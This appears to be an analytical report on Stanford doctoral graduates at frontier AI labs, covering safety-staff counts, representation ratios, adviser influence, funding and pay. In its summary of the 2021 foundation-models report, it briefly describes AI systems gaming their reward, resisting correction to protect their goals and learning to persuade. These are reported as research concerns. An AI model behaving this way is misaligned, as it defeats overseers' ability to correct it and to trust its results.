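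OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the figures were too low. Glass.ai had found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, which said that this "materially understates" the number and that safety was part of the work of all its key teams. The companies have an obvious interest in a higher figure, but Anthropic's objection is reasonable because someone who trains Claude to refuse dangerous requests may work on a team without "safety" in its name. All three companies again declined to provide their own numbers.

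Even the total size of a lab is uncertain. *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (Olson, 2026) gave that figure in February. Sci-Tech Today's *How Many People Work In Anthropic Statistics By Revenue And Region (2026)*, citing the data company Revelio Labs, gives 3,830 for the first quarter of the year. Anthropic's 119 safety staff would be 6% of the first figure and 3% of the second. Sci-Tech Today's page is a weak source, because it describes a one-year rise from 1,573 to 3,830 employees as 13.4% when it is about 143%.

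A larger problem with comparing Stanford's doctoral graduates to everyone at a lab is that most lab employees, many of whom work in sales, are not comparable with people who have doctorates in machine learning. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, classified the labs' open jobs in early March. Research made up only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier.

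These percentages are shares of advertised jobs, and one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none. Sales teams have been growing quickly, so researchers probably make up a larger share of existing staff than of vacancies. Google DeepMind is also different because Google's sales organisation distributes its Gemini models.

Another option is to count research papers instead of people. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* measures the safety share of the companies' published research, but its author calls the connection between that share and the real quantity of interest dubious. Labs have commercial reasons to keep capabilities research secret, so a company could publish mostly safety papers while nearly all its researchers worked on making models more capable.

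### Staff who change roles

Estimates of safety staffing can also go out of date within weeks. In early April 2026, shortly after Olson's column appeared, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to improve its security. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security.

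That is more than the 119 safety staff Glass.ai counted at Anthropic. Adding all 150 would raise the total to 269, and the share of a 2,000-person workforce from 6% to 13%, with no new hires. Glass.ai's definition would cover at least the engineers who went into security, but none of the three definitions used for the Stanford graduates would, because security, reliability and privacy are not alignment, interpretability or evaluation.

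The transfers were also temporary. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic began moving the engineers to security work in April. According to Anthropic, each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. A count in May could therefore have differed greatly from one in August.

Reorganisations at OpenAI have had a similar effect. The company set up its Mission Alignment group in September 2024 and disbanded it in February 2026, according to *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The group's six members went to research and product teams. OpenAI later put its safety teams under a vice president for "research and safety".

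Under the narrow definition, a member of Mission Alignment who kept the same research topic would still have gone from a known safety role to an unknown one.

### The representation ratio

The representation ratio compares the graduates with their colleagues:

ratio = share of the group's lab graduates in safety roles ÷ share of comparable lab staff in safety roles

A ratio of 1 would mean that Stanford's graduates are as likely as comparable staff to work on safety, and a ratio of 0.5 would mean they are half as likely.

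Under the broad definition, which is the closest to Glass.ai's wide one, between 24% and 82% of the 17 graduates are in safety roles. The next table shows those two shares divided by the share of safety staff in each of four possible comparison groups, assuming that each group includes all 373 people Glass.ai found.

| Comparison group | Share in safety roles | Ratio if unknown graduates are non-safety | Ratio if unknown graduates are safety |
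|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 3.4% | 6.9 | 24 |
| Technical staff, if half the workforce | 6.8% | 3.5 | 12 |
| Researchers, if 12% of the workforce | 28% | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| Researchers, if 7% of the workforce | 48% | 0.5 | 1.7 |

The 12% and 7% are the research shares of vacancies at Anthropic and OpenAI, applied to all four companies. The one-half figure for technical staff is only illustrative. The assumption about the 373 is also extreme, because some of them must be engineers or policy staff. Removing those people would raise the ratios in the last two rows. If the labs are right that Glass.ai missed many people, all the ratios should be lower.

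The ratio could therefore be anywhere from about 0.5 to 24, and even those limits are not firm, so these data can't support a representation ratio. Stanford's graduates could be half as likely as comparable researchers to work on safety, or several times as likely.

A fair comparison would also have to account for which labs the graduates joined. Nine of the 17 are at Google DeepMind, four at Anthropic, three at OpenAI and one at Meta. If Anthropic has proportionally more safety researchers than the other labs, graduates of a university that sends many people there will seem to favour safety even if they choose teams the same way as everyone else. Correcting for this requires each lab's safety share, but Olson's column gives a separate count only for Anthropic.

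Anthropic is also the only one of these labs with several graduates whose roles are all known. Three of its four graduates are in safety roles under the broad definition. If Anthropic has 3,830 employees and 119 of them work on safety, that share is about 24 times the share among all staff. If it has 2,000 employees, 12% of them researchers, and all 119 safety staff are researchers, the graduates' share is only 1.5 times the share among researchers. The two shares would be about equal if Tamkin's role were not counted as safety.

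## What does the pattern say about Stanford's research culture?

The graduates' careers are weak evidence about Stanford's research culture. A graduate's research subject predicts whether they went into a safety role better than their research group's stated aims or safety funding, neither of which predicts it well. The four lab employees known to be in safety roles all had advisers with posts in linguistics or psychology. Those advisers may have influenced their choice of role, or it may be a coincidence, since there are only four of them.

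In this section, "research culture" means what students learn from a group besides technical skill, such as which problems its members think are important and which careers they admire.

### Five explanations

Each of the common explanations for where the graduates went predicts something slightly different.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Research agenda | Graduates work on the problems their groups and centres call most important |
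| Adviser's example | Graduates make the same kinds of move as their advisers, and make them later |
| Start-up culture | Many graduates found or join young companies, whatever they studied |
| Prior interests | Jobs match what graduates cared about early on, even if their advisers worked on something else |
| Jobs on offer | Destinations change with the year of graduation, in much the same way as at other universities |

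These explanations can all be true, and they overlap. A student who already cares about safety may choose an adviser who works on it, which makes it hard to separate the student's interest from the adviser's influence later.

Start-up culture is the easiest explanation to check. It fits Chris Ré's group well, since start-ups dominate its list of former members, but fits the NLP Group badly, because many more of that group's former students are at universities than at start-ups. It also can't explain why one graduate at Anthropic works on alignment and another on pretraining.

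### The 2021 report on foundation models

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) is the fullest statement of the groups' agenda. It came out of an informal community of students, faculty and researchers that formed in March 2021 and also led to the founding of CRFM. More than 100 people wrote its 26 sections.

"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" has one section on AI safety and alignment, about four pages out of some 160. Alex Tamkin, Geoff Keeling, Jack Ryan and Sydney von Arx wrote it. None of them was a professor, while two professors, Tengyu Ma and Tatsunori Hashimoto, helped write the theory section that follows. Bommasani and colleagues say, though, that discussions between sections involved more people than the author lists show.

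Tamkin and his co-authors started from the problems that safety researchers had studied in the previous decade, mostly in systems trained by reward. Such a system may find a way to score well that its designers never wanted. It may also resist correction, because changing its goal would make it worse at achieving its current one.

Foundation models learn mainly by predicting data, so it wasn't obvious that these worries applied to them. The paper argued that they could still develop goal-directed behaviour. A model that learns to predict persuasive writing may learn to persuade, and a robot trained to imitate people in videos might punch its operator if some of the videos showed boxing.

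They also thought it would be hard to find out what such a model can do, for three reasons:

- People can apply one model to countless tasks, so no list of planned uses is complete.
- Abilities appear unexpectedly as models grow. Prompting worked in GPT-3 but barely at all in GPT-2.
- Small changes to a prompt can matter a great deal. GPT-3 got much better at addition when people put commas in the numbers.

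The section ends by describing two ways future models might contribute to a catastrophe. If power stations, weapons and banks all relied on adapted versions of one model, a single flaw could make them fail together. Institutions might also use models to maximise something easy to measure, such as profit or GDP, at the expense of human welfare. The section acknowledges that the models of 2021 might be far from posing such risks.

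In its introduction, "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" (Bommasani et al., 2021) argues that universities should act as a counterweight to companies, because they bring together many disciplines and have no commercial reason to ignore social harm. It also complains that most researchers can no longer afford to train the models they study. A graduate who followed this agenda would have had a reason to stay in academia, as the paper's lead author, Rishi Bommasani, did.

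Six of the 17 doctoral graduates now at frontier labs co-wrote the report: Drew Arad Hudson, Ananya Kumar, Eric Mitchell, Tamkin, Rohan Taori and Sang Michael Xie. None of the three in narrow safety roles did, but one of them, Sam Bowman, had left Stanford five years earlier, so his absence means little.

The sections they chose closely match their later jobs. Tamkin wrote about safety and went on to study societal impacts at Anthropic. Kumar, Taori and Xie, the three graduates at the labs who clearly do capabilities work, all worked on the theory section. It covers why training on one kind of data helps a model with different tasks. According to that section, good theory could guide technical decisions when experiments are very expensive.

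Four cases are too few for much confidence, but all four match, which fits better with graduates following their own specialisms than with all of them following a shared agenda.

### Human-centred AI and open models

Stanford HAI's programme covers much more than safety. In 2026 the university merged HAI with Stanford Data Science under the HAI name, with the computer scientist James Landay as director. *Stanford Merging AI and Data Science Institute* (2026) reports that HAI brought more than 400 scholars to the merger and had given out $60 million in grants. Landay described the aim as "shaping how AI affects people, communities, and society".

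If this agenda strongly influenced careers, graduates should have gone into societal-impacts research, but Tamkin is the only one of the 17 known to have done so at a lab. The connection is clearer among people outside the main count, such as Esin Durmus and Deep Ganguli, who both worked at Stanford before working on Anthropic's Societal Impacts team.

Percy Liang's current agenda is to build open models. His homepage asks people who want to do research with him to join Marin, a community that develops foundation models in public. According to Common Crawl, a non-profit he advises, Marin aims to build frontier models entirely in the open. The research questions on his homepage include how to combine datasets, how to deal with copyright and whether models can simulate societies. Alignment isn't among them, though Schmidt Sciences lists him under a programme heading that includes AI safety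 science.

Students who work on such a project learn to train a large model from start to finish, which is the skill a lab's pretraining team needs. This kind of research may therefore prepare people well for jobs at the labs, even though it is meant to weaken the labs' hold on the technology.

Liang said in Imbue's interview *Percy Liang, Stanford* (2024) that he had spent years on robustness because models that did very well on benchmarks often "fell apart" on unfamiliar data. After GPT-3 appeared, he decided that finding more ways to break models was "not where the action is" and turned to understanding them, using them and studying their social effects.

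In the same interview he objected to companies that promise to align models with human values, since a single organisation can't settle what those values are. He wanted a more democratic process than a few people deciding "behind closed doors". He also feared that people would lose their shared sense of reality if everyone had a customised model.

Other Stanford faculty have different concerns. Yejin Choi works on pluralistic alignment, which tries to make AI reflect many points of view, according to The Stanford Daily's *Meet Stanford's most influential AI figures of 2025* (2026). Carlos Guestrin, who directs the Stanford AI Lab, studies interpretability and ways to verify a model's output. Fei-Fei Li led a report on AI governance for California's governor, and legislators drew on it for the state's 2025 law on frontier AI. The catastrophes in Tamkin's section of the 2021 report are at one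 end of this range of concerns, with Liang's worry about who chooses a model's values closer to the middle. A student could hear serious concern about AI from any of these people without hearing that the best response is to join a lab's alignment team.

### Safety funding and teaching

Safety funders have supported Liang's group for about ten years. The first grant in the table came from the Future of Life Institute, through a programme that the institute says Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy funded. *AI Researcher Percy Liang* (Revathi Kumar, 2016) gives that grant's amount and purpose. *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (Good Ventures) gives the date of the planning grant, and *Stanford University — LLM-Generated Research Ideation Benchmark* (Longterm Wiki) gives the details of Hashimoto's grant.

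| Recipient | Purpose | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang | Detecting failures, robustness | By September 2016 | $255,160 |
| Liang | Planning a larger grant | March 2017 | $25,000 |
| Liang and three graduate students | Safety and alignment | July 2017 to July 2021 | $1,337,600 |
| Liang | Safety and alignment | November 2021, for three years | $1,500,000 |
| Liang | An engineer for HELM | After November 2021 | $250,000 |
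| Liang | Benchmark of AI agents' hacking ability | Not given | $2,937,000 |
| Hashimoto | Test of models' research ideas | Not given, for two years | $880,000 |
| Dan Boneh and Florian Tramèr | Machine learning security | Not given | $100,000 |

Liang's six grants come to about $6.3 million. The early ones paid for work on reliability and alignment, while the later ones paid largely for measuring what models can do. The hacking benchmark alone accounts for nearly half of the total.

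Open Philanthropy wanted to influence careers as well as research. It listed "building a pipeline for younger researchers" as a goal of the 2017 grant, and with the 2021 grant it again hoped to help train people to work on alignment.

If the money had worked that way, Liang's students would be unusually common in safety roles. Of the 17 lab employees, only Kumar and Xie are known to have had him as an adviser, and both do capabilities work. Jacob Steinhardt does work on safety, but outside the labs, and he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* the year before the 2017 grant. On its page about the grant, Open Philanthropy doesn't name the three students it supported, so all three may have gone into safety research at universities. A fair test of the grants would have to follow those students' careers.

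Such funding might not produce safety staff because the research can be useful for products as well as for safety. Much of Liang's work in those years was on robustness, which Kumar also studied. One result useful for both came from Kumar and his colleagues, who found that retraining a whole model for a new task can do worse on unfamiliar images than retraining only its last layer. They proved, for a simple two-layer network, that retraining everything can distort useful features from pretraining.

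Stanford's safety teaching is also wider than what the labs call alignment. The Stanford Center for AI Safety, which Clark Barrett and Mykel Kochenderfer direct, grew partly out of research on proving that software behaves correctly. Stanford AI Lab describes one test of a neural network that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. Researchers wrote down what the network should advise in a particular situation, then searched by computer for any input that would make it advise something else, and found one in 11 hours. This method needs an exact rule to check, and nobody has such a rule for whether a chatbot is honest.

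The university also has an introductory course on AI safety, and students run a group called Stanford AI Alignment. Bowman finished his doctorate before any of these existed. They are more likely to influence graduates who are not yet on the job market.

### Advisers' companies and lab jobs

Stanford's professors set an example of commercial work, though mostly outside the frontier labs. Liang co-founded two companies, Together AI and Simile AI. Ma and Hong Liu, a member of his research group, co-founded Voyage AI, whose software helps AI applications find relevant documents. According to AI Engineer's page on Ma, the database company MongoDB bought Voyage in February 2025 and later made Ma its chief AI scientist. Christopher Manning is on the team at the investment firm AIX Ventures. The firm's page *Christopher Manning* lists him as an adviser to three companies, including Lilt, which is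 run by Spence Green, a graduate of the NLP Group.

Liu's case is direct evidence that an adviser's start-up can lead to a student's. Green's is weaker evidence, because Manning may have become an adviser to Lilt after Green had decided to start a company. Kumar and Xie had two company founders as advisers and went to much larger employers.

Noah Goodman is the example most relevant to safety. According to LawZero's *Noah Goodman*, he has been a research scientist at Google DeepMind since 2024 while remaining a Stanford professor, and his work at DeepMind is on AI safety and post-training. SCAI's *Noah Goodman* (2025), a conference profile, lists him as a research engineer. Two of his former students, Jesse Mu and Tamkin, have had safety roles at Anthropic.

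Goodman's lab job can't have inspired Mu or Tamkin, because he took it too late. Mu finished his doctorate in 2023, and Tamkin was co-writing papers at Anthropic that year. Goodman could have encouraged their interest in safety before he took the job, and his students may also have influenced him.

The same timing problem affects the larger movement of professors to labs in 2026. *Le Big Tech svuotano le università* (2026) reports that The Atlantic counted more than 80 current and former professors at four AI companies. Computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo left Stanford for Meta's superintelligence group in July. One of his doctoral students had developed Marin's 32-billion-parameter model, according to *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, 张's summary of reporting by The Information. Outside computer science, Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business school, told Business Insider that she worried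 about losing faculty to the labs. The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026) reports that two of the school's professors, Andrew Hall and Chad Jones, will be away this year.

Nearly all the graduates in the count had chosen their jobs before the professors left. The departures may matter more to current students, who have fewer professors to work with and can see where the others went. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most colleagues who are on leave at labs to stay there. He used to hope that professors would bring what they learned in industry back to their classrooms.

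*Le Big Tech svuotano le università* also reports that researchers who leave universities for industry publish an estimated 65% fewer papers, and that the papers they do publish tend to be about safety rather than the abilities of the most advanced models. Anyone who judges former academics by their papers will therefore tend to overestimate how many work on safety.

### Pay and the wider job market

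The jobs on offer explain much of the general move from universities to companies. A study of about 42,000 AI researchers in the United States found that 68% worked in business by 2019, up from 48% in 2001. It also found that the pay gap between companies and universities had grown fivefold. *Специалисты по ИИ получают пару миллионов USD в год* (2026), a bb.lv column by the researchers who did the study, gives these figures.

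爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026) gives more detail from the same study. Annual pay for the top 1% of company researchers rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million, while pay for the top 1% at universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Researchers under 40 were about six times as likely to leave a university as older ones. About 70% of those who moved were still at a company five years later.

New graduates have had similar offers. Sternlicht (2025) reported salaries in the high six figures, sometimes above a million dollars, in *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs*. At the extreme, Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years. Sanders and Schneier (2026) use this example in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* to argue that such sums may make other experts reconsider their careers.

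Comparing Stanford with other universities can partly show whether it is different. According to figures that 爱范儿 takes from Stanford's own *AI Index Report*, 40.9% of new AI doctorates went to companies and 41.6% to academia in 2011. By 2022, 70.7% went to companies and 20% to academia. Of the 104 Stanford graduates with a known employer, 29 (28%) are at universities and research institutes.

These figures aren't strictly comparable. The national ones cover first jobs in a single year, whereas the Stanford count covers the current jobs of people who graduated over several decades, when academic careers were more common. Still, they give no sign that Stanford's groups push people out of academia more than groups at other universities do.

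Pay explains why graduates choose a lab over a university much better than it explains why they choose one team over another. No public figures show whether safety researchers earn less than colleagues in pretraining. If they earn similar amounts, pay would attract graduates to both kinds of team about equally.

The supply of safety jobs also matters, and the labs now hire for safety well beyond the usual fields. Tiku (2026) reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won his subject's most prestigious award and minutes later announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. His move shows that labs can recruit for safety from a department with no particular safety culture.

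### Advisers in linguistics and psychology

The overlap among advisers of Stanford graduates in safety roles suggests that advisers had an influence, though this evidence may be weaker than it first looks. Bowman, Mu, Tamkin and Zhengxuan Wu are the four graduates known to be in safety roles at labs under the middle definition. Christopher Potts and Manning, who both have posts in linguistics, advised Bowman and Wu. Goodman, a professor of psychology as well as computer science, advised Mu and Tamkin. Potts also advised Atticus Geiger, who is now at Goodfire.

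The table divides all 17 lab employees by whether they appear on the lists of Manning, Dan Jurafsky, Potts or Goodman, the four advisers with posts in linguistics or psychology.

| Lab employees | Number | Safety role | Other work | Team unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On at least one of the four lists | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| On none of them | 9 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

All the known safety staff are in the first row, and all the known capabilities staff are in the second. If advisers made no difference and the four safety staff were a random draw from the seven classified people, the chance of this exact split would be about 3%, because only one of the 35 possible draws produces it.

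Counting the ten people whose teams are unknown as non-safety staff also gives about 3%. But the result is sensitive to small changes. Hudson published with Manning as a student, though she isn't on his dissertation list, and moving her to the first row raises the figure to about 5%.

A more serious problem is that the test was chosen after the pattern had been noticed. With so few people, someone could also have looked for patterns by department, year of graduation, nationality or previous job. If there were ten such patterns to check and none was real, the chance of finding at least one as striking as this would still be about one in four.

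The full lists also weaken the idea that linguistics itself leads to safety work. None of Jurafsky's 31 graduates, many of them linguists, is known to be in a safety role at a lab. Of Manning's 33 graduates, only Bowman is in such a role. Students with a linguist as an adviser have usually gone into academia or to Google.

The remaining pattern is narrower and involves Potts and Goodman. Each has two former students in the lab count, and all four are in safety roles. Long Ouyang, a former member of Goodman's group, may be a fifth case. The group gives no employer for him, but a researcher of that name was first author of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions with human feedback. If he is the same person, he did preference training at OpenAI, which counts as a safety role only under the broad definition.

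Work in these two groups could plausibly prepare people for safety research. Goodman's research interests, as SCAI lists them, include how people reason about other people's traits and states. Psychologists can't see a thought, so they design experiments in which different hidden processes would lead to different behaviour. Alignment researchers do something similar when they test whether a model is honest or has merely recognised a test. Potts and Goodman also helped develop causal abstraction, which Geiger and Wu use to look for the hidden process inside a network, and experience with that is clearly useful to an interpretability team.

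The same facts would also fit if students chose advisers who matched interests they already had. Students who want to know how a machine represents meaning have good reason to choose Potts or Goodman, and those who want to know why large-scale training works have good reason to choose Ma or Liang. The advisers may then have taught them useful methods without changing what they cared about. Tamkin's section of the 2021 report shows that he was interested in safety well before he had a lab job, but not whether the interest began before he met Goodman.

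Professors choose students too, and the job market now affects whom they choose. The Information reported that Naomi Saphra, an incoming professor at Boston University, would consider how likely applicants were to leave early for a company. If Stanford's professors do the same, their graduates' careers will partly reflect whom they admitted.

The most likely explanation for the pattern seems to be students' own choices, combined with training in a subject the labs wanted. This explanation doesn't depend on special encouragement from advisers, and it also accounts for the graduates who do capabilities work. Chance is almost as likely. Finding out where the ten unknowns work would help to decide between the two. If Abi See, Urvashi Khandelwal, Yun-Hsuan Sung and Mitchell, the four in the table's first row, all turned out to do capabilities work, having a linguist or psychologist as an adviser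 would look much less important.

### Careers as evidence of hiring

A sceptic could object that none of this is evidence of culture, because a career shows whom a company hired and not what a person wanted. The objection is partly right. A graduate ends up in a safety role only if a safety team makes an offer and the graduate accepts it:

share in safety roles = share offered a safety job × share of those who accept

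Suppose safety teams make offers to 40% of one university's graduates, who mostly find the work dull, and half accept. At another university, the teams make offers to only 20%, who are all eager to do the work and all accept. In both cases, 20% of graduates end up in safety roles, although the two cultures are very different. The representation ratio couldn't distinguish them either, even if the labs published their staffing.

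But research culture also affects hiring. Labs hire people with relevant experience, and students get that experience from the projects their groups encourage. Wu could apply for interpretability work because he had spent years on it with Potts and others. Careers can therefore be evidence of the skills students learn in a group, even if they are weak evidence of the group's values.

Graduates' own accounts could fill part of the gap, but few have published any. Xie's stated research interests fit his job at OpenAI, which suggests he chose the subject willingly. Steinhardt's argument for public scrutiny of AI models is a reason to do safety work outside a lab. Wu doesn't say why he chose Google DeepMind over a university.

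The Berkeley professor Anca Dragan gave a more explicit reason for her move when she joined Google DeepMind. According to 爱范儿, she said she needed its data, computing power and budget to do frontier safety research. That reason would apply equally to a Stanford graduate, and it has more to do with resources than with what her university valued.

People usually write these accounts of their choices after taking the job, often on pages their employers will read. Early interests don't always predict later work either, as Kumar's move from machine learning safety to model building at Meta shows. A survey of which offers graduates turned down would be more informative than one of why they liked the job they took. A graduate who turned down a better-paid pretraining job to work on alignment, or the reverse, has shown a preference.
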